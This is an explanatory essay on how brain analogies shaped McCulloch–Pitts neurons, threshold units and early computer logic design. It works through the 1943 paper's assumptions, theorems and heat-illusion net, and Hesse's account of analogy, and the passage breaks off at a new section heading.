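# Brain analogies behind McCulloch–Pitts neurons, perceptrons and artificial neural networks

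## Neurons, artificial units and the uses of an analogy

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that a computer evaluates by passing numbers through many simple, connected units. Such networks underlie most of today's artificial intelligence (AI), including systems that translate text, recognise speech and play board games better than any human. Their name comes from neuroscience. In 1943, the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published a description of nerve cells as logical switches, from which the units descend. Researchers still disagree about how closely these networks resemble brains and how much the analogy helped the people who built them.

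### The biological neuron

A neuron is a nerve cell. Most neurons have three working parts: dendrites, which are branches that collect signals from other cells; a cell body, or soma, where those signals combine; and an axon, a thin fibre that carries the result onward. Neurons vary enormously in size and shape. Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick (2001) report in *Nerve Cells* that a single human neuron can have from 1 to about 100,000 inputs, and that axons range from a fraction of a millimetre to about a metre long, for those running from the spinal cord to the foot.

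A synapse is the junction where one neuron's axon meets another neuron. At most synapses, the end of the axon releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses a tiny gap between the cells and briefly changes the voltage across the receiving cell's membrane. Excitatory synapses bring the receiving cell closer to producing its own signal, and inhibitory synapses move it further away.

Gerstner, Kistler and colleagues, in *Neuronal Dynamics*, give typical figures for neurons in the cortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. The voltage inside a resting neuron is about −65 millivolts relative to its surroundings. One excitatory input raises it by about 1 millivolt, and the effect fades. When only a few inputs arrive, their effects roughly add. If the total climbs 20 to 30 millivolts above rest, the cell reaches its threshold, and the voltage shoots up by about 100 millivolts and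 falls back within 1 or 2 milliseconds. This pulse, called the action potential or spike, travels down the axon without changing shape. On these figures, it takes about 20 to 50 incoming spikes within a short window to set off one outgoing spike. Immediately afterwards, the cell cannot fire again, however strong the input.

A spike either happens in full or not at all, which physiologists call the all-or-none law. Henry Bowditch found it in heart muscle in 1871, and Edgar Adrian supplied experimental evidence for it in nerves. Byrne, in *Resting Potentials and Action Potentials*, compares the spike to a burning fuse. A match that is too cool does not light the fuse, and one that is hotter than necessary does not make it burn brighter.

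Byrne uses H. K. Hartline's early work on the horseshoe crab to show how a nerve signals the brightness of a light. Hartline placed electrodes on the animal's optic nerve and showed the eye one-second flashes of different intensities. Very dim flashes did not change the recording. Brighter flashes produced spikes, which became more frequent but not larger as the light grew stronger.

A neuron can be modelled mathematically in two ways. Over a millisecond or so, it either fires or stays silent, so it can be compared to a proposition that is either true or false. Over a longer period, its output is a firing rate, which can take many values. Some artificial units are based on the first model and others on the second, and an argument that relies on one does not necessarily apply to the other.

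### The artificial unit

An artificial unit takes several numbers and returns one:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, and the unit multiplies each input by its own weight w. The bias b is a constant that makes a high output easier or harder to reach, and f is a fixed function that turns the total into the output y. A weight is analogous to a synapse. A large positive weight resembles a strong excitatory connection, and a negative weight resembles an inhibitory one. The analogy has some biological basis, since the synapses on a neuron differ in strength. The teaching text *How to Decide When You're a Neuron* describes the cell's 10,000 or so inputs as "weighted differently".

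In a threshold unit, f returns 1 if the total is zero or more and 0 otherwise. Requiring the weighted inputs to add up to at least 1.5 is the same as setting b to −1.5. With that value of b, a unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, and both weights set to 1 computes the logical function AND. The inputs 1 and 0 give 1 + 0 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the output is 0. The total is above zero only when both inputs are 1, which gives 0.5. If b rises to −0.5, the same unit computes OR.

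| x₁ | x₂ | Total with b = −1.5 | Output (AND) | Total with b = −0.5 | Output (OR) | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |

A third input with a weight of −1 would inhibit the unit. With all three inputs to the AND unit on, the total is 1 + 1 − 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, so the unit stays off.

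The last column of the table shows XOR, or "exclusive or", the function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. It differs from OR in only one row, but no choice of w₁, w₂ and b makes a single threshold unit produce it. XOR has therefore become the standard example of a function that a single unit cannot compute. A network with more than one layer can compute it. A layer is a group of units that work side by side on the same inputs, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A "deep" network has many layers.

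Shimon Ullman (2019), in *Using neuroscience to develop artificial intelligence*, describes how the weights of a large network are usually set. The builders collect training examples, each pairing an input with a desired output, and an automatic procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs come close to the desired ones. The error measures the remaining gap. If the desired output is 1 and the network returns 0.3, the gap on that example is 0.7, and training adjusts the weights to make some total of these gaps small. Training automatically finds changes like the one above, where moving b from −1.5 to −0.5 turned AND into OR. It has succeeded when the network also gives correct outputs for inputs that were not among the examples.

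Many modern units replace the sharp threshold with a function that rises gradually or in proportion to its input, so the output can be 0.3 or 4.7. If such a number has a biological counterpart, it has to be a firing rate, because a single spike is all-or-none.

### What the unit leaves out

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* distinguishes two ways that models simplify. A modeller can leave out properties that seem irrelevant, as an astronomer does when tracking a planet's position and ignoring its colour. A modeller can also deliberately include something false, such as a frictionless surface, because the true version is too hard to handle. The artificial unit does both. It leaves out the chemistry of the synapse, and it treats addition as exact, although real neurons add their inputs only approximately and the approximation fails when many spikes arrive close together.

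Some of these distortions are easy to undo. Gerstner and colleagues themselves start from a very simple neuron, which sums its inputs, lets the sum leak away over time and fires at a threshold, and then build more general models on it. Builders of AI systems have mostly had no reason to do the same. Ullman, a computer scientist, observes that deep networks omit "almost everything that we know about neurons". Real neurons come in many types that differ in shape and chemistry, and the inhibitory cells alone take a variety of forms that probably do different jobs. Cortical circuits also have rich connections between neurons at the same level and from higher levels back to lower ones. The networks Ullman has in mind use a small set of nearly identical units. He finds their success surprising given these omissions, at least to anyone who hoped that neuroscience would guide AI.

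Whether an omission matters depends on what the unit is used for. A unit that ignores neurotransmitters is useless for studying the effect of a drug but may be adequate for sorting photographs, so a list of differences does not by itself refute the analogy.

### Three parts of an analogy

The philosopher of science Mary Hesse gave the standard treatment of this problem in *Models and Analogies in Science* (1963). Her best-known example compares the molecules of a gas to billiard balls. The positive analogy consists of the properties they are known to share, such as mass. The negative analogy consists of the known differences, such as the colour of the balls, which molecules lack. The neutral analogy consists of the properties not yet known to be either shared or different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) traces part of this vocabulary to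 John Maynard Keynes in 1921.

Hesse set the two sides of a comparison next to each other in columns. For the neuron and the unit, the columns might begin like this:

| Biological neuron | Artificial unit | Part of the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| Many inputs, one output | Many inputs, one output | Positive |
| Inputs of differing strength, which roughly add | Weighted inputs, which add exactly | Positive, within limits |
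| Brief pulses in continuous time | One number per evaluation | Negative |
| Many cell types | A few uniform types | Negative |
| Synapses that change with experience, by processes still under study | Weights that change so as to reduce an error | Neutral |

Research happens in the neutral part of the analogy, because each entry there is a question someone could answer. An entry that was neutral in 1943 may be plainly negative ten years later, once physiologists have better instruments, and the people who use the analogy may not notice.

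Neuroscientists use the analogy to explain the brain, with the network as a model, while engineers use what is known of the brain to work out what a machine might do. Because the same diagram of units and connections can serve both purposes, it is easy to mistake success in one for success in the other. A network that recognises faces well is a good machine, but showing whether it also explains how people recognise faces takes separate evidence.

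### Illustration, heuristic and evidence

People use the same analogy for quite different purposes. An illustrative use only helps someone understand or remember. When a lecturer calls a network's weights its "synapses", as Ullman says the field does, the word has no effect on the network, and the mathematics still holds if the likeness turns out to be poor.

People use the analogy heuristically when they take ideas from it and then test those ideas on their own merits. Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind call this "inspiration" in *Neuroscience-Inspired Artificial Intelligence* (2017). One of their examples is dropout, a training method in which only a random subset of the units processes each example. Its inventors got the idea from the randomness in how real neurons fire. Engineers kept it because it helped networks handle new inputs, and they would have had the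 same reason to keep it wherever the idea had come from.

In an evidential use, the likeness itself is a reason to believe something. Hassabis and colleagues defend this use as well, under the name "validation". In their view, if an AI method performs worse than its developers hoped, and neuroscientists then find that the brain relies on the same method, the developers may infer that more engineering effort is likely to succeed. This argument depends more on the likeness to the brain than the dropout case does, because its conclusion is supposed to be credible before anyone has made the method work.

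*Analogy in the natural sciences* (Bartha, 2015) sets out Hesse's three conditions for an inference from analogy. The two systems must share observable likenesses. Within the source system, the shared features must be causally related to the feature one wants to infer. And no feature essential to the source may be among the known differences. The last condition is difficult to apply to brains and networks because, according to Ullman, it is unclear which aspects of the biological circuitry are computationally essential. If so, nobody can rule out that artificial networks lack something essential.

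Philosophers also dispute whether an analogy can ever make a hypothesis more probable. Hesse later argued that it can, provided the two things share concrete features and not merely a mathematical form. Bartha denies this, arguing that everyone already knew of the likenesses when they first judged how probable the hypothesis was, so pointing them out adds nothing new. In his view, an analogy can at most show that an idea deserves a serious test. His objection seems weaker against "validation" as the DeepMind group describes it, because a discovery that the brain uses a certain method is new information. But the argument then depends on the causal condition that the method must be part of why the brain performs well, in a way that would carry over to a machine with different parts.

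Hassabis and colleagues also call the human brain the only existing proof that human-level general intelligence is possible. Their argument is sound, but it shows only that some physical system can be intelligent, not that a network of highly simplified units can be.

### Four ways an analogy could have done work

An analogy can also guide research for decades. Nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as something like tuning forks, so they searched the light that atoms emit for the patterns of a vibrating string or fork. Quantum theory eventually gave an entirely different explanation of that light. The search still led to discoveries, some of them because the results did not fit the analogy. A research programme can therefore succeed under a wrong analogy, so its success is weak evidence that the analogy was right. The Stanford entry on analogical reasoning mentions a worse outcome,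 in which a misleading analogy becomes entrenched and researchers start to construct data that conform to it.

For the history of neural networks, it helps to separate four kinds of contribution, since they call for different evidence.

1. *The analogy supplied a component.* Someone took a particular mechanism from biology and built it into a system, where it does a job. The biological finding must have come first, the designers must have known of it, and the system should get worse without the part.
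2. *The analogy directed the search.* It led people to work on networks of simple learning units when they might have worked on something else, even if the techniques that made those networks succeed came from mathematics or physics. This is harder to establish, because it depends on what the same people would have done without the analogy.
3. *The analogy sustained people and money.* It kept researchers and funders committed through years of poor results. Letters, memoirs and grant records bear on this, and the likeness need not be accurate for it to be true.
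4. *The analogy supported a conclusion.* People believed some claim about machines, or about brains, because of the likeness. Here accuracy matters a great deal.

Citations are an unreliable guide to all of these. An author may develop a mathematical idea first and add a reference to the brain later to make the idea more appealing. Conversely, Hassabis and colleagues maintain that AI researchers have often drawn on neuroscience without acknowledging it.

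These distinctions matter in practice today because brain analogies are common in two areas of AI safety research. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network's behaviour by what happens inside it. In both areas, some researchers use the brain as a guide to how a network might represent what it has learned or how a machine might come to care about people. A wrong belief about what a powerful system is trying to do could do far more harm than a wrong guess about dropout, which wastes a few days of an engineer's time.

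What did biology contribute at each step from the threshold unit of 1943 to the networks of 2026, and what came from logic, statistics, physics or control theory? Does that record justify using the brain as a guide to understanding and aligning AI systems?

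## The McCulloch–Pitts neuron, 1943

A group at the University of Chicago had been writing equations for networks of nerve fibres for several years before 1943, when histories of neural networks often begin. Its leader, Nicolas Rashevsky, was a theoretical physicist from Ukraine. While working at Westinghouse, he had studied how small droplets divide, noticed a resemblance to dividing cells, and turned to biology. *(Physio)logical Circuits* (Abraham, 2002) describes the theory of nerve excitation that Rashevsky first presented in 1933. In this theory, a stimulus produces two "substances" in the fibre, one exciting and one inhibiting. Differential equations describe how fast each builds up, given the strength of the stimulus and how far the two substances already are above their resting levels. By 1936 Rashevsky was joining these model fibres into simple networks.

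Rashevsky accepted the all-or-none law. *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain* (Piccinini, 2004) describes him as following mainstream physiologists in taking the firing rate as the quantity that mattered. McCulloch and Pitts started from the same law but treated a neuron's firing or not firing as true or false, so something other than the law must have led to the different choices.

Rashevsky did no experiments. According to one story, the physiologist A. J. Carlson walked into his office, found a desk, a chair and a pencil, and asked where the apparatus was. Rashevsky argued that physicists get practical results from studying material points and ideal fluids, even though neither exists. This works because real things share properties with the idealised ones within certain limits. The argument is a reasonable defence of a simplified neuron, provided that somebody later finds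 out where the limits lie.

Two members of the group developed ideas close to those in the 1943 paper. Alston Householder assumed that a fibre under constant stimulation settles at a level of activity equal to a constant plus an amount proportional to the stimulus, and worked out the steady states of networks with closed loops. Walter Pitts, a runaway teenager who attended classes without enrolling and studied logic with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, generalised Householder's results in 1942. To simplify the mathematics, Pitts assumed that every fibre in a circuit takes the same total time to pass on its effect, and used that time as his unit. He also posed what he called the inverse network problem, which was to construct a network that produces a given pattern of activity over time. The group therefore had the network, the equal time steps and the design problem before anyone in Chicago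 introduced logic.

### Psychons

Warren McCulloch introduced the logic. In *What Is a Number, that a Man May Know It*, McCulloch (1960) said he had always wanted to turn epistemology, the theory of knowledge, into an experimental science. In the 1920s he tried to invent a smallest possible mental event, which he called a "psychon". A psychon either happened or did not, and it happened only if its cause had happened, so its occurrence implied the cause. It "proposed" this fact to later psychons, and psychons combined into the equivalents of more complicated propositions.

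Around 1929 it occurred to McCulloch that the all-or-none impulses of neurons might be psychons, or logical atoms of the mind. On this account, he already had the idea of such atoms when he noticed that neural impulses resembled them, and did not derive his logic from recordings of nerve cells.

The account comes from McCulloch, decades later, and Piccinini cautions that no earlier records of the project survive and that McCulloch was careless with dates. In the version that Cowan quotes in *Neural networks*, the realisation about neurons falls in 1921, two years before McCulloch says he took up the logic of propositions. McCulloch gave a more ordinary origin in a letter to the physiologist Ralph Lillie in early 1943. He wrote that the theory began as "a mere calculus for keeping track of observed realities", which he used for seven years before noticing what it implied about knowledge. That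 sounds like laboratory shorthand, but in the same letter he puts neural pulses in one-to-one correspondence with psychons, and he never names an experiment that persuaded him that neurons do logic.

Jerome Lettvin, a close friend of Pitts, wrote that McCulloch and Pitts came to think of neurons as logic gates because of David Lloyd's demonstration, in 1939–41, of direct excitation and inhibition between single neurons. Piccinini doubts this because McCulloch had professed the idea since the early 1930s, the 1943 paper does not cite Lloyd, and Lettvin himself once said in conversation that Lloyd's work had "nothing" to do with it.

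The three references in the paper are all books on logic. The paper's central premise is that a neuron's response is equivalent to a proposition about the stimulus that caused it. McCulloch and Pitts explain only that one of them reached this view many years earlier, through "considerations impertinent to this argument", which they leave out. They open with a review of physiology, and they note that some inhibition takes less than a millisecond, which is too fast for a chain of intermediate cells, so it must act on the inhibited neuron directly. They took the all-or-none pulse, the threshold, the summing of inputs and direct inhibition from biology, and the idea that a pulse represents a true or false proposition from McCulloch's theory of mind.

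McCulloch met Pitts around the end of 1941, and Pitts soon moved in with McCulloch's family. McCulloch had been stuck for years on closed loops of neurons. If each event implies its cause, an event in a loop seems to be one of its own causes. Labelling every event with its time removes the paradox, because a neuron firing now and the same neuron firing three steps ago are different events. The mathematics of the loops was still hard, and by McCulloch's account Pitts did most of it with techniques McCulloch did not understand. Rashevsky's journal, the *Bulletin of Mathematical Biophysics*, published the result in December 1943.

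### Five assumptions

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, adopt five physical assumptions.

| Assumption | Standing in 1943 |
|---|---|
| 1. A neuron's activity is all-or-none | Accepted for the single pulse |
| 2. A fixed number of synapses must be active almost together to fire a neuron, whatever it did before and wherever on the cell they sit | Known to be false |
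| 3. The only significant delay is at the synapse | A rough approximation |
| 4. One active inhibitory synapse prevents firing absolutely | Undecided |
| 5. The structure of the net does not change | Known to be false |

Their own review of physiology contradicts the second assumption. A neuron is briefly silent after a pulse, then its excitability returns, sometimes rising above normal, before it sinks below normal and slowly recovers. McCulloch had seen similar effects at Yale, where he and the physiologist J. G. Dusser de Barenne stimulated the motor cortex of monkeys. Abraham recounts that when they stimulated it twice, 13 seconds apart, the second response was much smaller, an effect they called extinction. When the stimuli were only a few seconds apart, the second response could be larger, which they called facilitation. These were responses of whole patches of cortex, but they showed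 that the effect of a stimulus could depend on what had come before it.

McCulloch and Pitts acknowledged that the fifth assumption conflicts with the fact that animals learn. They were less definite about the fourth, which concerns inhibition. They wrote that experiments had not yet shown whether inhibition was absolute or relative, and that they would assume it was absolute. Piccinini nevertheless lists this assumption among those they admitted were false.

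McCulloch and Pitts defended the third assumption by observing that slow axons are usually short and fast ones usually long. Their own figures cast some doubt on it. Even in the fastest axons they mention, which carry impulses at about 150 metres per second, an impulse takes nearly 7 milliseconds to travel a metre, while they put the synaptic delay at a little over half a millisecond. The mathematics also requires more than the assumption states, because all neurons must update in step. Nothing in the review of physiology shows that they do. Equal steps allowed McCulloch and Pitts to replace differential equations with logic, and Pitts had already used them in 1942 for convenience.

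McCulloch and Pitts knew that their model was a simplification. McCulloch later wrote that the formal neurons were "deliberately as impoverished as possible". He explained to Lillie that, although as a psychiatrist he was perhaps more interested in malfunctions of the nervous system, the model also excluded all of them because they belonged to a theory of error and he wanted a theory of knowledge. The paper was not unusually abstract for the Chicago group. In 1945 Rashevsky remarked that it rested more directly on experimental observation than some of his own earlier work.

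### The firing rule

In modern notation, let Nᵢ(t) be 1 if neuron i fires at step t and 0 if it does not. Let nᵢⱼ be the number of excitatory synapses that neuron j makes on neuron i, and let θᵢ be the threshold of neuron i. Then:

Nᵢ(t) = 1 if Σⱼ nᵢⱼNⱼ(t−1) ≥ θᵢ and no inhibitory input to i fired at t−1; otherwise Nᵢ(t) = 0

The McCulloch–Pitts neuron differs from the threshold unit with weights and a bias. The weight of an input is the number of synapses it makes on the neuron, so it is always a whole number. A single active inhibitory input stops the neuron from firing, whereas a negative weight would only lower the total. Every neuron takes one time step to respond. The rule doesn't adjust the synapses or the threshold, so the person who designs the net decides what it does.

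With every threshold set at 2, four small nets are enough to build the rest:

| Function | Connections | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Neuron 1 makes two synapses on neuron 2 | N2(t) = N1(t−1) |
| OR | Neurons 1 and 2 each make two synapses on neuron 3 | N3(t) = N1(t−1) or N2(t−1) |
| AND | Neurons 1 and 2 each make one synapse on neuron 3 | N3(t) = N1(t−1) and N2(t−1) |
| AND-NOT | Neuron 1 makes two synapses on neuron 3; neuron 2 inhibits it | N3(t) = N1(t−1) and not N2(t−1) |

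In the OR net, either input alone gives a total of 2, which is enough to make the neuron fire. In the AND net, one input alone gives 1, which is too little, and both together give 2.

No net can compute NOT by itself, because a neuron cannot fire when all its inputs are silent. McCulloch and Pitts generalise this limit in their Theorem III: a loop-free net can realise a logical formula only if the formula is false when all its parts are false. XOR, which no single threshold unit can compute, meets this condition. One neuron computes "input 1 and not input 2", another computes "input 2 and not input 1", and a third takes the OR of the two, so the answer arrives after two steps. The opposite function, which is true when the inputs agree, does not meet the condition because it must be true when both inputs are silent.

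Theorems I and II show that every net without loops has a formula of this kind for each neuron, and that every formula built from delay, OR, AND and AND-NOT has a corresponding net. The proof also shows how to build the net, starting with the innermost bracket and working outwards, adding delay neurons wherever two signals would otherwise arrive at different times. For loop-free nets, this solves a logical version of Pitts's inverse problem.

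### A net that mistakes cold for heat

McCulloch and Pitts apply the recipe to an illusion of the skin. If a cold object touches the skin for a moment, the person feels heat. If it stays longer, the person feels only cold, with no warmth beforehand. Let N1 be the heat receptor, N2 the cold receptor, N3 a neuron whose firing goes with a sensation of heat, and N4 one whose firing goes with a sensation of cold. They ask for a net that satisfies:

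N3(t) = N1(t−1) or [N2(t−3) and not N2(t−2)]

N4(t) = N2(t−2) and N2(t−1)

The construction needs two extra neurons, a and b.

1. Neuron a repeats the cold receptor one step late: a(t) = N2(t−1).
2. An AND net joins a and the receptor, which gives N4(t) = a(t−1) and N2(t−1). The cold receptor must have fired on two successive steps.
3. An AND-NOT net gives b(t) = a(t−1) and not N2(t−1). Neuron b fires when the receptor was on and then went off.
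4. An OR net joins b and the heat receptor: N3(t) = N1(t−1) or b(t−1).

Suppose that the heat receptor stays silent throughout. For a brief cold, the cold receptor fires at step 1 only:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 (cold receptor) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| N4 (cold felt) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
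| N3 (heat felt) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The person feels heat at step 4 and never feels cold, as required. For a longer cold, the receptor fires at steps 1 to 4:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 (cold receptor) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| N4 (cold felt) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
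| N3 (heat felt) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The net first signals cold, with no heat before it. But at step 7, after the cold has gone, it produces a flash of heat, although McCulloch and Pitts had said that the sensation would be "only of cold". This happens because the formula detects when cold stops but doesn't measure how long it lasted. An extra neuron that repeats a one step late and inhibits b easily fixes this. It keeps b silent unless the receptor was also off just before the pulse, so the brief cold still produces heat and the long cold does not.

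The slip doesn't affect the theorems, since the net does exactly what the formula specifies, but it shows how loosely the example is tied to real skin. McCulloch and Pitts chose "for simplicity" to make "brief" mean one synaptic delay and "long" mean two. With a delay of about half a millisecond, almost any real touch ought to count as long, though more delay neurons could lengthen these times. They offered the net only as a possible mechanism, and added that other assumptions about the receptors would produce the same illusion with different nets. They concluded that what a person perceives depends on the wiring between the skin and the sensation as well as on the world.

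### Rival physiologies, equivalent nets

McCulloch and Pitts use four theorems to defend their conclusions against the objection that some of their five assumptions about neurons may be false. Each theorem takes a different alternative assumption and shows that, for any net obeying it, some net obeying the original five gives the same results, though possibly later.

Theorem IV deals with inhibition. Suppose an inhibitory pulse only raises the threshold by 1. Take a neuron with threshold 2 that is inhibited by neuron 1 and receives two excitatory synapses from each of neurons 2 and 3. When neuron 1 is silent, neuron 2 or neuron 3 alone can fire the cell. When neuron 1 is active, the threshold is 3 and both must be active. A net with absolute inhibition can do the same in two steps. One neuron computes "2 or 3, and not 1", another computes "2 and 3", and a third fires if either of them does.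 Conversely, a net with threshold-raising inhibition can reproduce absolute inhibition if each inhibitory axon has so many synapses that a single pulse raises the threshold too high for the neuron to fire.

Theorem V covers extinction, which McCulloch and Pitts model as a threshold that rises after a neuron fires and then returns to normal. To get the same effect with a fixed threshold, they run chains of different lengths from the neuron back to itself, each ending in inhibitory synapses. Pulses return after one delay, two delays and so on, and inhibit the neuron by the amount its threshold would have risen.

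Theorem VI covers facilitation and temporal summation, in which pulses that arrive at different times add up. Suppose a neuron should fire only if its input fired on both of the last two steps. The input connects to it once directly and once through a delay neuron, so the older pulse and the newer one arrive together. An experimenter who sees pulses adding up over time in a large net therefore cannot conclude that single neurons add them up over time, because the wiring could be responsible.

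Theorem VII concerns learning. McCulloch and Pitts imagine an axon ending that at first cannot excite the next neuron but permanently becomes an ordinary synapse if it is ever active at the same moment as that neuron fires. For example, suppose neuron 1 responds to a bell, neuron 2 responds to food, and neuron 3 starts salivation. Neuron 3 should fire whenever neuron 2 does, and also whenever neuron 1 does if the bell and the food have ever come together. A memory neuron m with threshold 2 can achieve this without any synapse changing. Neurons 1 and 2 each make one synapse on m, and m makes two synapses on itself, so the bell and the food together make m fire, and it then fires at every step. Neuron 3, which also has threshold 2, receives two synapses from neuron 2, one from neuron 1 and one from m, so the bell alone can make it fire only after the pairing.

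The net behaves as if it had learned, but its structure is unchanged. A pulse circulating in a loop takes the place of the changed synapse. The designer must provide such a loop in advance for every association the net might need, and the theorem does not specify which associations would be useful. Perceptrons later learned in a different way, by changing their weights.

The substitution would fail as physiology anyway, for a reason McCulloch and Pitts give themselves. They describe learning as a change that survives sleep, anaesthesia, convulsions and coma, but a memory that consists of a circulating pulse would disappear the first time the pulse stopped. They wrote that "neither of us conceives the formal equivalence to be a factual explanation". They thought facilitation and extinction really depend on continuous changes in threshold, with electrical and chemical causes. Given the theorems,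 propositional logic can describe the net whichever physiology turns out to be right.

If many different mechanisms yield the same formula, finding that the formula fits is no evidence for any one of them. McCulloch and Pitts accept this, noting that an indefinite number of nets realise any given formula and that nobody can infer a unique net from behaviour. They also limit the equivalence to purposes for which the exact time an impulse takes to cross the whole net does not matter, which excludes cases such as an animal avoiding a predator. Cowan judges that their work established the validity of making formal models of brain mechanisms, "if not their veridicality".

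### What the nets can compute

Many accounts credit McCulloch and Pitts with proving that their nets can compute anything a Turing machine can. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a finite set of internal states and an unlimited tape on which it reads and writes symbols. Alan Turing introduced it in 1936 to define computable numbers.

In one short passage, McCulloch and Pitts say that a net with a tape, scanners to read it and suitable outputs to operate it can compute the same numbers as a Turing machine. Without the tape, they say, nets with loops can compute some of those numbers but not all. They call these facts "easily shown" and give no proof. In 1948 McCulloch wrote to a colleague that the paper showed that such nets can compute any computable number, and Piccinini traces the misunderstanding of the paper partly to him.

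The tape matters because a net alone has a limited number of firing patterns. A net of 10 neurons has at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Suppose it receives one run of pulses, then a second, and its output must show whether the two are equally long. If the first run can be any length, some two different lengths will leave the net in the same pattern, and its later output cannot distinguish between them. A larger net can handle longer runs, but it still has a limit.

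Loops also let a net respond to events at any distance in the past. The memory neuron in the last example registers that something has happened at least once. A ring of n neurons passing a single pulse around counts steps in cycles of n. McCulloch and Pitts tried to characterise everything that nets with loops can do, but Piccinini finds this part of the paper sketchy, partly wrong and almost impenetrable. The logician Stephen Kleene later solved the problem afresh.

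McCulloch and Pitts wrote that the match between their nets and Turing machines gives a "psychological justification" for Turing's definition of computability, because whatever an organism can compute is computable in his sense. This assumes that brains have the same limits as their nets. Piccinini finds it ironic that later writers took the resulting theory as evidence that the brain is a computing machine, since McCulloch and Pitts had simplified neurons so that logic and Turing machines could describe them.

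### From pulses to propositions

In the paper's last section, "Consequences", McCulloch and Pitts apply their theory to psychology, knowledge and psychiatry. They now say that the smallest possible psychon is the activity of a single neuron. Because that activity is "inherently propositional", they conclude that all mental events are about something and that the basic relations of psychology are those of two-valued logic. The firing of an OR neuron does not show which input caused it, so they argue that a brain cannot fully reconstruct its own past and that our knowledge of the world must be incomplete. They add that psychiatrists never need a patient's history for a prognosis, since the present state of the net determines what it does next. They explain purpose by feedback, as in a system that acts to reduce the difference between its input and some internal activity. McCulloch credited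 that idea to a 1943 paper by Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow.

According to Piccinini, McCulloch and Pitts idealised neurons until they could map inferences between propositions onto neural events and back. They also assumed that each pulse has propositional content, meaning that it represents a claim about the world that can be true or false, and that this content directly explains thought. They wrote as though the idealisation justified the claim about content, which Piccinini calls "dubious at best".

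In 1938, the engineer Claude Shannon showed that the logic McCulloch and Pitts later applied to neurons also describes electrical switching circuits. An AND circuit made of relays has the same structure as their AND net. Since nobody thinks a relay has ideas, the structure alone cannot give a pulse its meaning.

The structure also does not determine which logical operation a neuron performs. If silence, instead of firing, stands for "true", the AND neuron computes OR, because it is silent whenever at least one of its inputs is silent. The cell and its synapses are the same in both cases. Only the convention about which state counts as true differs, and a wiring diagram does not show that convention.

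McCulloch had a partial reply. He held that a psychon implies its cause, and he told Lillie that neural activity stands to the outside world as a proposition stands to what it proposes. On this view, a pulse means whatever normally sets it off. That would fix the convention, but it doesn't account for the heat illusion. Neuron 3 fires after real heat and also after a brief cold. If its pulse means whatever sets it off, it means "heat or a brief cold", which is true in both cases, so there is no illusion. The person is mistaken only if the pulse means "heat" alone. McCulloch and Pitts stipulate that meaning when they introduce neuron 3 as one whose activity implies a sensation of heat. According to Piccinini, McCulloch never explicitly formulated the problem of how mental states come to have content, let alone solved it.

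## Computer design adopts the logical neuron and neurophysiology leaves it, 1945 onwards

The first people to put McCulloch and Pitts's nets to practical use were building computers. The difficulty McCulloch and Pitts had with meaning did not trouble them, because an engineer who designs an adding circuit decides what a pulse means and doesn't have to discover it.

### The EDVAC report

In June 1945, the mathematician John von Neumann wrote *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, about an electronic computer planned at the University of Pennsylvania. The report was the first widely circulated description of a machine that keeps its program in the same memory as its data. The only publication he cited was the 1943 paper by McCulloch and Pitts.

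Von Neumann wrote that, like McCulloch and Pitts, he would ignore the more complicated aspects of neurons, such as temporal summation, relative inhibition and the after-effects of stimulation on the threshold. He noted that telegraph relays or vacuum tubes could easily imitate the simplified neurons. He then drew the computer's circuits as networks of idealised elements, each with excitatory and inhibitory inputs, a small whole-number threshold and a fixed delay.

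Addition shows why the thresholds were useful. In each column of a binary sum, a circuit must add a digit from each number and a carry from the previous column. Suppose that each of three elements, with thresholds 1, 2 and 3, receives all three inputs. The element with threshold 2 gives the new carry. The sum digit is 1 if exactly one input is on or if all three are, so it is 1 when the threshold-1 element fires and the threshold-2 element doesn't, or when the threshold-3 element fires. For 1 + 1 + 0, the elements with thresholds 1 and 2 fire, which gives a sum digit of 0 and a carry of 1, or binary 10 (two).

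The assumptions behind McCulloch–Pitts nets described real neurons poorly but worked well for designing computers. Designers can install a clock to make a computer's parts update in step, which nobody had shown that neurons do. They can also keep the wiring fixed and choose components that switch fully on or off.

Piccinini traces logic design, a part of modern computer engineering, to this technique of building circuits from a few standard nets, which engineers now call logic gates. Alan Turing cited von Neumann's report in his 1945 plan for a British computer, and by 1946 he was using the report's notation.

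It is hard to separate what biology contributed to computer design from what logic contributed. The same logic describes Shannon's circuits, whose relays have two states whether or not neurons do. McCulloch–Pitts nets added an explicit time delay and a symbol that did not commit the designer to particular hardware, so von Neumann could work out what the machine should do before anyone settled the electronics. The nets did not have to describe nerve cells accurately to be useful in this way.

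### What a finite net can recognise

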